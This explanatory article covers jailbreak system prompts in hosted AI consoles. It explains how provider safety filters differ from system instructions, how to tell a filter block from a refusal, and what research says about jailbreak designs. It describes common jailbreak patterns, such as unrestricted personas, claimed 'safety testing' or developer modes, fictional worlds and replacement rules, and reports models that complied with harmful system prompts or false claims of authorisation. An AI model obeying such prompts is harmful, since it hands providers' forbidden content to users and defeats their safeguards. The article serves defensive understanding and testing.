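# Jailbreak system prompts in hosted model consoles: how they are built, shared and patched

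## Hosted model consoles, system prompts and safety filters

A jailbreak system prompt is a set of standing instructions meant to make a hosted AI model produce content that its provider forbids. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it text over the internet. People write, share and sometimes sell these prompts, often promising that they will switch off the model's safety filters. Whether any text could do that depends on how a request is put together and where along its path the provider can intervene.

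### Consoles and chatbots

A hosted model console is the web page or programming interface through which developers send requests to a hosted model. In Google AI Studio, for example, a developer tries out instructions on one of Google's Gemini models in a browser, then presses a button to get code that calls the same model through the Gemini API, the programming interface that a finished application uses. A typical project might be a customer service bot that talks only about one company's product. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) limit both tools to people aged 18 or over who are building for professional or business purposes, and state that the tools are "not for consumer use".

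The Gemini chatbot, by contrast, is a finished product, and Google has already decided how it should behave. In the console, the developer makes many of those decisions, mainly by writing the standing instructions. According to Google's quickstart guide for AI Studio, developers can change these instructions during a conversation. Google has since added the option to save them as templates and reuse them across chats.

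The developer and the end user are often different people. A company writes the instructions, and its customers, who usually cannot see them, type the questions. But according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for model behavior, a model that receives a request through the API cannot detect whether a separate end user exists. Anyone who pastes a system prompt into a console to test it is both the developer and the end user.

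### What a request contains

A request includes a system prompt, a user message and settings. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the rest of the conversation. The user message holds the question or task. The settings, which the developer picks from a fixed list, include safety thresholds, the ratings at which a safety filter blocks text. Google calls the system prompt "system instructions", while OpenAI calls it a developer message and reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds.

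In AI Studio, the box for system instructions and the controls for safety settings are in the same side panel, which may be one reason people confuse them, but they are separate parts of a request. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample request in which the system instruction is "Be as mean as possible" and the user message asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The safety settings apply the strictest threshold to four categories of harm (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content). In the sample result, the filter gave the reply a harassment score of about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as a medium probability, and blocked it, so the program received no text.

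The model may well have been as mean as the developer asked, but the filter worked from the settings, which the instruction could not change. Google describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and its *Understand and configure safety settings* calls them "a guardrail, not an instruction". When a filter blocks a reply, it deletes the text and sends the model no feedback.

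So writing in a system prompt that the filters are off does not change any filter threshold. The model still receives that text as input, and it may change what the model writes, which the output filter then rates.

### The four points of control

The provider can act on a request at four points: an input filter, the model's own refusal, an output filter, and a later review of the account. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring afterwards. The aim is to limit the damage if one safeguard fails.

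For example, a novelist might use a writing application that a small company has built on a hosted model. The company's system prompt tells the model to help with crime fiction, and the company has left the violence filter at a medium threshold. The novelist asks for a scene in which two brothers fight in a restaurant kitchen and one gets hurt.

The input filter is a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) that rates the request before the model writes anything. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and grade each on four levels, from safe to high. Microsoft generally rates violence in fiction as low if the fiction does not glorify it, and rates graphic depictions of violence as medium. Its default policy blocks content rated medium or high, so the novelist's request would most likely go through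 on Microsoft's service. If the filter did block the request, the application would receive an error and the model would not start writing the scene.

**The model's refusal.** The request now reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from fixed "root" rules down through OpenAI's own system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions to guidelines that context alone is enough to override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no developer or user can override, from defaults, which they can. A kitchen fight breaks no hard rule, and a model that follows OpenAI's guidance assumes good intent when a request is ambiguous, so it writes the scene.

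OpenAI also gives an example much closer to a jailbreak system prompt. The model receives a system-level message that it is in a special "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies, followed by a request for plainly forbidden content. The correct response is to refuse, because a root rule overrides the system-level message. The same message in a developer's system prompt would have even less authority.

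This is the behavior OpenAI intends, but the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model can generalize wrongly from the examples it has seen. Many jailbreaks target refusals because a refusal is a learned tendency that sufficiently odd or persuasive text can sometimes shift, whereas a filter threshold stays fixed until the developer changes it.

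The **output filter**, a classifier, then rates the reply. The novelist's request was mild, but the scene may have come out bloodier. If the filter rates the scene as graphic, it blocks it, even though the prompt got through. The novelist then sees nothing or, if the application displays text as the model produces it, a fight that stops halfway.

Filters also differ in what they measure. Microsoft's levels rate how severe content is, while the Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might think the second is more severe. One provider could therefore block a sentence that the other allows.

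Output filters do not always run. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through without it, and the response includes an error note about the missing filtering. A user who gets a surprising reply in that case would be wrong to credit the system prompt.

Providers also **review use over time**. Microsoft monitors for content and behaviour that suggest a breach of its terms, separately from its filters. On its paid services, Google keeps prompts and responses for a limited period to detect and prevent breaches of its use policy and to make legally required disclosures. OpenAI uses automated monitoring and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The novelist's scene should give none of them cause to act, but a customer who sends a stream of forbidden requests may lose the account. This review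 can happen after the reply has been sent, so a user whose prompt gets past the first three controls can still face consequences.

Four points are enough to describe a text conversation. Microsoft is adding checks for agents (models that carry out tasks with other software), covering what they send to tools and what the tools send back.

### Jailbreaks, roles and permitted changes

Providers define jailbreaks slightly differently. Google defines them as "prompts designed to bypass safety filters". Microsoft describes them as user prompts that aim to provoke a model into behaviour it was trained to avoid, or into breaking the rules the developer set in the system message.

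Microsoft's definition also assumes that the attacker is a user and that the system prompt is one of the targets. With a jailbreak system prompt, the attacker is in the developer's position, so there may be no developer's rules to break, only the provider's. To cover both cases, a jailbreak can be defined as a prompt written to make a model produce content that its provider's rules forbid. A jailbreak system prompt is a jailbreak used as the system prompt.

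Most system prompts that give a model a role are not jailbreaks. The example in Google's quickstart guide tells the model that it is an alien living on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, and later gives it the name Tim, a cheerful tone and a limit of three paragraphs. Roles can also be rude. Under OpenAI's guidelines, models should avoid swearing, but a user can override that guideline by asking for a realistic pirate. Jailbreaks often use roles too (Microsoft mentions "intricate roleplay"), but they use them to obtain something that the provider forbids.

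Changing a safety threshold is different again, because the provider offers developers that option. Google's terms make developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, and in the same paragraph forbid them to try to bypass the protective measures. Google gives the example of a developer of video game dialogue who decides to allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. The company behind the novelist's application could also loosen its settings if the filter were cutting off too many fight scenes partway through, though Google reserves the right to review applications that do this.

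On recent Gemini models, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on, and the Gemini API's jailbreak detector is one of those filters. When a seller shows a violent passage and claims that a prompt disabled the filters, they may already have been off.

A provider's built-in protections stay on even when a developer sets every adjustable filter to "off". Google says that its built-in protections cover harms including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and that developers cannot modify or disable them. It separately describes fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal data such as financial account numbers. Google's cloud platform documentation names only these two kinds of material as subject to fixed filters, so it is somewhat unclear how much of the longer list a separate filter enforces and how much depends on the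 model's training.

### False positives and false negatives

Any control that sorts text can make two kinds of error. It can block legitimate text, such as a novelist's scene, which is a false positive, or let through a reply that the provider's rules forbid, which is a false negative. A detector's false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it misses.

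With a given detector, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from a machine learning course, explains this with a spam filter. A filter that labels an email as spam only when it is at least 99.99% sure will almost never catch a legitimate message, but it will probably miss a good deal of spam. A lower threshold catches more spam, but also more legitimate messages. Harmful and harmless texts can get similar scores because, for example, a threat in a novel can use the same words as a real one. Any threshold the provider chooses will therefore misclassify some texts.

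In practice, a provider decides how many false positives it can tolerate and then catches as many jailbreaks as it can within that limit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks in their test set while staying under fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed an increase of at most half a percentage point on a set of multi-turn conversations. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot, the finished system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which amounts to about 19 more refusals.

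A better detector can improve this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system in which a first check looks at all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second, more thorough classifier. During a month of live traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the system refused 0.05% of queries. The earlier paper's figure was 0.38%, but the two papers measured different things on different traffic, so the drop is only a rough guide to progress. The later paper also makes a closer comparison, between the two-stage system and an earlier single classifier. The two-stage system needed far less computing power, and testers found serious weaknesses in it at a little over half the rate, but it refused slightly more of the traffic (0.050% against 0.038%).

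None of these refusal figures is strictly a false positive rate, since some of the refused requests were presumably real attempts to get forbidden content. But most people who use a hosted model are not attacking it, and even a low refusal rate can affect many queries. At one refusal in 2,000, a service that handles a million queries a day refuses 500. False negatives are harder to count because a jailbreak that the detector misses looks like ordinary traffic in the logs. To estimate how many it misses, a provider has to have people attack the system.

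## Finding out which safety control acted

Some people who share jailbreak system prompts claim that a line of text can set every safety threshold to its most permissive level. A developer can check this claim against the request format, which shows where thresholds are set, and the response, which usually shows which control acted.

### Where a threshold comes from

Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, the reference for the interface Google recommends for new projects, lists `system_instruction` and `safety_settings` as separate fields at the same level of a request. The `system_instruction` field is a plain-text string. The `safety_settings` field is a list, and each item pairs a harm category with a threshold. For example, a developer who wants a strict hate speech filter adds an item with the category `hate_speech` and the threshold `block_low_and_above`.

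If the developer types the same words into the system instruction, they stay in that text field, and nothing in the documented format copies them into the settings list. The model may well answer that its filters are now off, but that answer isn't evidence, because the thresholds are not in the model. According to Google's *Generating content*, the reference for its older interface, the settings list applies to both the request and the reply, and it overrides the default for each category it names. Any category missing from the list keeps its default.

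Other providers separate the two similarly. The *Cancel a response* page of OpenAI's programming reference describes the `instructions` field as a message inserted into the model's context, the text the model reads. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a developer attaches a filter configuration to a deployment (a copy of a model set up for that customer) or names one in a header outside the messages. If the header names a configuration that does not exist, the service returns an error.

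A system prompt could appear to set thresholds in one case, where a developer has written a program that reads the prompt and fills in the safety settings from it. The program would be setting the thresholds, so the same prompt would have no such effect in anyone else's console.

The system prompt still matters. In guidance from 2025, Google reported that well-written system instructions are often more effective than safety filters at producing safe replies. If instructions can make replies safer, they can presumably also make them less safe, though they don't change the filter's threshold.

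Documentation describes how a service should work, so it cannot rule out a bug. But anyone who claims that a prompt changes thresholds is in effect reporting a serious fault in the provider's servers, and should be able to demonstrate it.

### Google's categories and levels

As of October 2026, Google offers five adjustable categories in the Gemini API:

- **Harassment** covers abusive, threatening or bullying content.
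- **Hate speech** covers content that incites hatred or promotes violence against people because of certain attributes.
- **Sexually explicit** covers sexual material.
- **Dangerous** covers content that promotes or enables dangerous activities.
- **Jailbreak** covers prompts designed to bypass safety filters.

The jailbreak category concerns a prompt's purpose, while the other four concern a text's content. It is also recent. In November 2025, the fifth category on Google's list was civic integrity, which covered election-related queries. A reference page for one of Google's software libraries now marks civic integrity as deprecated and includes jailbreak. However, the Google Cloud guide lists only the first four categories, and the guide for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, still lists civic integrity as available on some models. A developer who wants jailbreak detection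 should therefore check the reference for the exact service in use.

The developer picks one of four levels for each category. If a history teacher's application quotes an insulting wartime pamphlet, and the filter rates the text as having a medium probability of being hate speech, the level alone determines whether the filter blocks it.

| Level in AI Studio | Value in the Gemini API | Ratings that it blocks | The pamphlet, rated medium |
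|---|---|---|---|
| Block most | `block_low_and_above` | Low, medium and high | Blocked |
| Block some | `block_medium_and_above` | Medium and high | Blocked |
| Block few | `block_only_high` | High | Allowed |
| Off | `off` | None | Allowed |

The pamphlet and its rating are the same in every row. Moving the slider from "block some" to "block few" lets the text through without any change to the system prompt. A screenshot of the quoted pamphlet would look the same whether the text appeared because of a jailbreak, a slider change or a default setting.

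### How the default moved to off

In July 2024, Google set the default to "block some" for all four categories it then offered. A developer who did not change the setting got a filter that blocked the pamphlet. By November 2025, Google had changed the default to "block none" for its newer stable models and kept "block some" for the others, with separate rules for civic integrity. By October 2026, the default was off for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Google attributes this to the models' "inherent safety" and says their default behaviour covers most uses.

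Gemini 2.5 models are now the oldest supported models in Google's Firebase guide, which marks them as deprecated. So the adjustable filters default to their most permissive level on nearly any Gemini model a developer would choose today.

The change of default could also make an old jailbreak prompt appear to start working. For example, a developer might have built an application in 2024 without setting any thresholds, then later switched to a newer model. The filter used to block text rated medium, but now it lets that text through. Somebody who tried the same prompt before and after the switch might conclude that the prompt had bypassed the filter. The new model may also refuse more or less often than the old one, which makes the results even harder to compare.

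Google's documentation is not always a reliable guide to which filter settings applied on a given day. The November 2025 page still stated that developers could not turn the filters off in AI Studio, although a table higher up the page listed "off" as an AI Studio level. The current Google Cloud guide gives "off" as the default in its main text, but a code sample further down labels "block medium and above" as the default. Developers can avoid relying on the default by setting the threshold in every request, since an explicit setting overrides it.

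### What stays blocked

Even with every adjustable filter off, Google's built-in protections still run and the model can still refuse. Developers can recognise some of the built-in blocks by their codes. On Google Cloud, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually means that a filter found child sexual abuse material, and `SPII` means that a reply contained sensitive personal information. Built-in protections may explain some of the blocks that users report with all their filters off.

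A check unrelated to the harm categories can also stop a reply that may be reciting existing source material. Google Cloud reports this as `RECITATION`. A novelist whose model starts to repeat a published poem could lose the reply this way and wrongly blame the violence filter.

### Probability and severity

A text's probability and severity ratings often differ. Google gives friendly insults as an example of high probability and low severity, and medical or historical discussions that mention violence as an example of low probability and high severity.

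Developers cannot switch from probability to severity on the Gemini API. Google's software library has a field for choosing the method, but Google notes that the Gemini API does not support it. Google Cloud calculates both ratings, and its developers can choose between two methods. `PROBABILITY` uses only the probability rating, while `SEVERITY` uses both ratings and blocks a text if either one reaches the threshold.

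A sample response in the Google Cloud guide shows how much the method can matter. Its hate speech scores are about 0.11 for probability, rated negligible, and about 0.28 for severity, rated low. The filter blocked this reply for a different reason, a dangerous content probability of 0.95. But if the developer had set hate speech to the strictest threshold, which blocks anything rated low or above, the filter would also have blocked the reply for hate speech under the severity method, though not under the probability method.

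Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method is the default on Google Cloud. The guide lists the severity method, while the programming reference lists the probability score as the default if the developer does not specify a method. The filter in the Google Cloud web console uses only probability. So a developer could try a text in the web console, send the same text from a program with the same threshold, and get a different result. If the developer had also edited the system prompt between the two tests, they might wrongly attribute the difference to the edit.

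### "Off" and "block none"

The "off" and "block none" settings both let all text through the adjustable filters. With "block none", Google still calculates safety ratings and returns them with the reply so that developers can apply their own rules, whereas replies with "off" carry no ratings. The Gemini API page of October 2026 lists only "off". Google Cloud lists both, but restricts "block none" to some users.

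Safety ratings can help someone judge a seller's claim. If the seller produces a full Google Cloud log with no safety ratings, the filters were most likely off from the start. If the log shows a high probability rating and no block, the setting was probably "block none", because even "block few" would have stopped that text. If the rating is medium and there was no block, the setting could also have been "block few". A cropped screenshot isn't enough to establish whether the filters were off or which setting was used.

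### Telling a filter block from a refusal

When a Gemini API filter blocks something, the request fails with an HTTP 400 error. Google's page of October 2026 lists the codes that come with this error. The code `safety` means that a safety filter blocked either the input or the reply, but the developer can't tell from it which one was blocked. The codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` apply only to the input, and their error messages begin with "Input blocked:". In AI Studio, the developer sees "Content blocked" and can hover over it to see the category and the probability.

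When the model itself refuses, the request succeeds and the reply is a refusal in ordinary prose, perhaps with an explanation or a safer suggestion. The software treats this as a normal answer.

Google's older interface, which many existing applications still use, reports blocks in two fields. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response includes a `blockReason`. If a filter blocks the reply, the text is missing and `finishReason` gives the reason, such as `SAFETY`. When the model itself refuses, `finishReason` is `STOP`, as it is for any other finished reply. Other values include `MAX_TOKENS`, which means that the reply reached its length limit. Developers therefore have to check `finishReason` to know whether a safety filter caused a missing or shortened reply.

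The text of a refusal can also mislead, because it may come from the developer's own system prompt. One of Google's sample system instructions lists prohibited topics and tells the model to reply "I am unable to help with this request" when a prompt touches one of them. The model would then be following the application's instructions, but a reader would probably attribute the reply to a provider's filter or the model's training. A different system prompt could remove the sentence without bypassing any of Google's protections.

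End users have even less information. Google sensibly advises developers to catch filter errors and show a friendly message instead of a blank screen, but this can make a filter block look the same as a refusal to the user. Only someone with access to the raw response can tell them apart, so it makes sense to ask for it when somebody claims to have beaten a filter.

### Microsoft's filters

Microsoft sets the default filter threshold for text models to medium in all four of its harm categories, for both prompts and replies. The default for image generation is low, which is stricter. Developers can set the threshold separately for prompts and replies, so an application for crime writers could accept a violent request and still filter a graphic reply.

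These thresholds measure severity, and Microsoft applies each one to everything at or above its level, so a threshold of low blocks the most. Microsoft describes this backwards on two of its newer pages. On its guardrails page, it labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", next to descriptions that show the reverse. A developer who followed the labels and chose high for safety would get the loosest active filter.

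Any customer can move the filters' thresholds between low, medium and high, but turning the filters off requires Microsoft's approval. Jailbreak detection returns a yes-or-no result for the user's prompt instead of a severity level. It is on by default, but Microsoft says all customers can turn it off. Microsoft's service also hosts OpenAI models, so a jailbreak that works on a model through one company's service may fail on the same model through the other's.

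If a developer assigns a set of filters to an agent, Microsoft applies that set instead of the underlying model's, so someone who checks only the model's settings can misjudge which filters acted. In Microsoft's example, the violence threshold is high on the model and low on the agent, so the service checks what users send to the agent at the low threshold. The agent's filters in this example don't cover tool calls, so the service doesn't scan them for violence.

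When the filter blocks a prompt, the developer receives an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`. The message in Microsoft's sample error is "The response was filtered", although another field correctly identifies the prompt as what was blocked. When the filter blocks a reply, the request still counts as successful and the finish reason is `content_filter`, so a developer who counted only errors would miss every blocked reply.

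### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's moderation guide describes an optional setting that returns moderation scores for the input and output alongside the model's reply. The model still generates its reply as normal, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The guide describes no threshold at which OpenAI itself would block the text. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag because it may discuss the harmful subject, so a flagged reply does not prove that a jailbreak succeeded.

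OpenAI does its own filtering. Its programming reference lists `content_filter` as one reason a response may be incomplete. This is separate from the optional scores, so a developer who never asked for scores could still see `content_filter`.

Several Claude models have classifiers that Anthropic marks as always on. *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier intervenes, the response ends with the stop reason `refusal`. The HTTP status code is 200, which means success, so monitoring based only on error rates will not detect the refusal. The classifier can act partway through a reply, after some text has already reached the user. Another field can identify the policy area, and Anthropic lists three: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract a summary of the model's reasoning.

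Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for both classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself, which can be confusing. *Handle streaming refusals* says that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. But an Anthropic guide to billing for Claude Fable 5 says that classifier blocks and model refusals are distinct and that both can show up in the stop reason. On Claude, then, a refusal in prose with a normal stop reason points to the model, while the stop reason `refusal` probably points to a classifier, especially if the details include a policy area.

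Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a developer can usually still get an answer by sending a blocked request to another Claude model, which Anthropic offers to do automatically. This is a legitimate feature for harmless requests that a classifier has blocked, but it complicates jailbreak tests because the answer may have come from a different model than the one the tester named. The tester should therefore check which model replied. Developers cannot adjust the classifier's threshold, though Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers less restrictive classifiers to qualifying security professionals.

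The table sets these options side by side.

| Service | What the developer can adjust | Starting position | Jailbreak detection | Sign of a filter block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Four levels in each of five categories, by probability | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Adjustable, off by default | HTTP 400 with a code such as `safety` or `jailbreak` |
| Google Cloud | Levels in each category, by probability alone or with severity | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | In the library's list of categories but not in the guide's | A block reason or a finish reason such as `SAFETY` |
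| Microsoft | Severity thresholds, separately for prompts and replies; off only with approval | Medium for text | On by default; customers can turn it off | HTTP 400 for a prompt; finish reason `content_filter` for a reply |
| OpenAI | Whether to request moderation scores, and how to act on them | No scores unless requested | Not among the moderation categories | `content_filter` as the reason for an incomplete response |
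| Anthropic | Whether to retry on another model; reduced blocking for approved security work | Classifiers always on for the models that have them | Reported by policy area, with no separate jailbreak setting | Stop reason `refusal`, with HTTP 200 |

### Putting a claim to the test

A developer can test whether a system prompt changes the filter thresholds without sending a forbidden request. Google's own example about insulting the universe after stubbing a toe would work, because it is harmless but still triggers the harassment filter at the strictest level. The developer sends it with and without the line that claims to switch off the filters, first with the thresholds at "block most" and then with them off. Models word their replies differently each time, so each combination needs several runs.

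If the filter still blocks replies at "block most" with or without the line, the line has not switched the filter off. If the reply gets through with the filters off, with or without the line, the line was unnecessary. If the model declines in prose without the line but answers with it, the prompt has changed the model's behaviour, which is a real effect but not the one claimed.

Testers are most likely to be misled by a reply that gets through at "block most" only when the line is present, because the line may have led the model to write something milder without affecting the filter. On services that return safety ratings, the ratings can show whether this happened. If the reply was rated negligible, the filter worked correctly in letting it through. A reply rated medium that passed a threshold of "block low and above" would be evidence of a fault in the filter, and worth reporting to Google.

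The tester should also record the date and the exact model. Google Cloud does not update the adjustable filters of a model version after releasing it, so a test there should stay valid for as long as that version is in use. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating, so the same text could get a different score a few months later.

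## Recognising a jailbreak system prompt

A system prompt can change how the model answers, including whether it refuses, but it cannot change a filter threshold. Anyone who reviews system prompts, such as those written by a company's customers, therefore has to distinguish attempts to defeat refusals from ordinary instructions. Much of the published evidence on what such attempts look like dates from 2023, and most of that concerns text typed into a chat. Studies that test the system prompt separately are newer and fewer.

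### Common designs

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, sorted them into groups and named the larger groups after what the prompts did. Five designs stand out:

- **Unrestricted persona.** The prompt gives the model a new character and insists, usually several times, that this character need not follow the provider's rules.
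- **Claimed special mode.** The prompt states that the model is running in a mode for developers or testers, in which the usual rules do not apply.
- **Fictional world.** The prompt sets up an invented place or a simulated computer and puts the forbidden instructions inside it.
- **Claimed exemption.** The prompt declares the conversation an exception to the model's normal ethical rules.
- **Replacement rules.** The prompt tells the model to discard the provider's instructions and supplies a new list.

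Many prompts use more than one of these five designs. The earliest large group, "Basic", did little more than set up a persona, and its prompts averaged 426 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Prompts in the "Advanced" group averaged 934 tokens. They claimed a special mode, told the model to disregard earlier instructions, suggested that its knowledge was out of date and demanded an answer even when it had none. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which labelled the techniques people used in a set of jailbreaking challenges, likewise gave most conversations several labels. A reviewer can therefore check each prompt for all five designs.

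Some groups of jailbreak prompts are easier to recognise by the reply they demand. One group requires profanity in every sentence. Another requires two answers, a normal one and one from a second character who always contradicts it. A comedy writer might make both demands, and neither is forbidden in itself.

### How the 2023 collection came about

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They identified the jailbreaks mainly by how users had labelled their own posts. They took posts tagged as jailbreaks from general Reddit forums and every prompt from a forum devoted to jailbreaking. On one website, they searched for "jailbreak" in the title, description or text. Only the two datasets, with 216 prompts between them, had no such labels, so two of the researchers sorted those by hand. In all, the team identified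 1,405 jailbreak prompts, about 9% of those gathered.

Because users can mislabel their posts, three people independently judged a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So readers largely agree on which prompts are jailbreaks, at least under the study's broad definition.

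The researchers grouped the 1,405 prompts by wording. They compared every pair using Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, and used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 clusters, about 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. The researchers read the 11 largest and named them.

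This method catches copies well. If someone changes the persona's name and adds a paragraph, the new version will probably land in the same cluster as the old one. But two prompts that describe the same special mode in entirely different words will land in different clusters, so 131 is a count of text families and probably overstates the number of distinct ideas.

Length alone is a weak sign of a jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary ones, which puts the ordinary average at about 370. They also grew longer over the year. But averages for the 11 large clusters ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens, so prompts in the shortest cluster were typically shorter than ordinary ones. Legitimate system prompts can also be long, since a company may need to describe its products, tone and prohibited topics.

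These figures don't describe what people write for the models of 2026. On the one website that recorded which model a prompt was for, about 90% of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5. The designs have dated less than the figures, and OpenAI's guidelines from October 2025 still warn models about personas and special modes.

### Exploit and payload

A jailbreak usually has a reusable part and a forbidden request that changes from one use to the next. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls these the exploit and the payload. People often share an exploit with a marked gap at the end, where each user inserts their own request.

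How widely a jailbreak spreads depends on how many people can use it. A single-purpose jailbreak, such as a long story built to extract one particular scene, is useful only to people who want that scene. A general-purpose jailbreak may take as much work to write, but thousands of people with different aims can paste it in unchanged. Piet and colleagues think most jailbreaks in circulation are general-purpose for this reason, but they present this as a belief, not a measured result.

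A console also makes it easy to put the exploit in the system prompt and send the payload later as a user message. A reviewer who sees only the system prompt may then find no harmful request, and a filter for harmful subject matter may have nothing to rate.

When Piet and colleagues tried to use the 2023 collection to train a detector, they found its labels too loose for the purpose. They started with 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks and had 2,674 left after removing duplicates. Of these, they excluded 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, mostly lengthy stories meant to draw explicit content from weakly protected models. Key phrases that often occur in general-purpose jailbreaks pointed to another 318, of which 223 proved genuine. The researchers read the remaining 1,320 one by one and gave each of them one of six labels:

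1. a general-purpose jailbreak without a payload
2. a general-purpose jailbreak with a payload
3. a jailbreak for one specific use, such as a role-play
4. a harmful request with no jailbreak
5. a harmless or borderline prompt
6. instructions to the reader on how to use a prompt

That left 866 exploits without a payload and 72 with one, together about 35% of the de-duplicated entries. (The paper also gives a total of 900, which does not match this breakdown.) The 35% is not an accuracy rate for the 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues labelled as jailbreaks, because the later team began with more than twice as many entries and applied a narrower definition, and the earlier team had not designed its dataset for training detectors. But the definition behind the 1,405 figure does include a good deal of explicit storytelling that nobody could reuse for another request.

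### Why a model may comply

Providers train models to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them, and the two kinds of training conflict. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) note that training a model to follow instructions can make it more likely to comply with malicious requests, while safety training often makes it too cautious about harmless ones. A jailbreak system prompt exploits this conflict by presenting a forbidden reply as following the developer's instructions.

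OpenAI's remedy is to train models on its ranking of instructions (its own rules first, then the system prompt, then the user), which Guo and colleagues define precisely. Start with the set of all possible replies, *B*₀. Take the roles in order of authority, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that role *i* would accept. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

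Each role may narrow the choice of replies left by the roles above it, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave no reply at all. In one case from OpenAI's guidelines, a developer's system prompt tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full, and a user then asks for the full text of a children's book. OpenAI's rules on creators' rights have already ruled out full-text replies, so the developer's permission has no effect. The model should decline and offer a summary. If the user had also asked for a reply in French, the model could still have written its reply in French.

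Under the guidelines, lower-level text should also not change how the model interprets a higher-level rule, even if it uses the commands, moral appeals, logical arguments or new personas common in jailbreaks. Among messages of equal rank, a later instruction replaces an earlier one. A developer's replacement rules can therefore properly override their own earlier instructions, but not the provider's.

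To teach this ranking, Guo and colleagues built exercises with simple rules, such as including a given word in every reply or never revealing a PIN. Each exercise has a high-priority instruction, a gap for a lower-priority message and a short program that checks the reply. A second model fills the gap with a message meant to make the model in training break the rule, testing and revising candidates as it goes. The model in training earns a reward if it still follows the high-priority instruction. The researchers left out jailbreak requests because a simple program cannot reliably judge the replies. They also added exercises in which a harmless request merely looks forbidden, so that the model could not score well by refusing everything. Without those exercises, the average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

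The training helped GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, resolve more conflicts correctly, raising its average across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When OpenAI also put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour on a separate set of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. General quality declined modestly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat falling from 0.71 to 0.66.

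The average obscures the lack of measured improvement on the kind of conflict a jailbreak system prompt creates, which is between OpenAI's system message and the developer. On OpenAI's internal test of longer conversations, the score for these conflicts stayed at 0.86 after training. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between OpenAI's system message and the user. This is one test of one small model, and its conversations were not specifically jailbreak system prompts. Still, good results against hostile users do not guarantee equally good results against a hostile developer.

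Other tests of the ranking have given mixed results. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes one that gave eight models 41 pairs of conflicting instructions. Some models followed the ranking, some showed no effect of it, and some reversed it. The paper also describes a study in which researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect which role a piece of text came from. The probes assigned text to a role if it merely sounded like that role. If models partly infer authority from style, that would help explain why a false claim of a special mode sometimes works.

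### Tests of the system prompt itself

Anthropic's 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 gave excessive compliance with harmful system-prompt instructions its own section. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model resisted misuse better than its predecessor overall but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Overall resistance to misuse and resistance to harmful system prompts can evidently move in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

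Newer models are not always more resistant. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Prompts that declare a special mode or an exemption rely mainly on such claims. The model also complied more often than other recent Claude models when told in the system prompt to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. However, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's own chat service.

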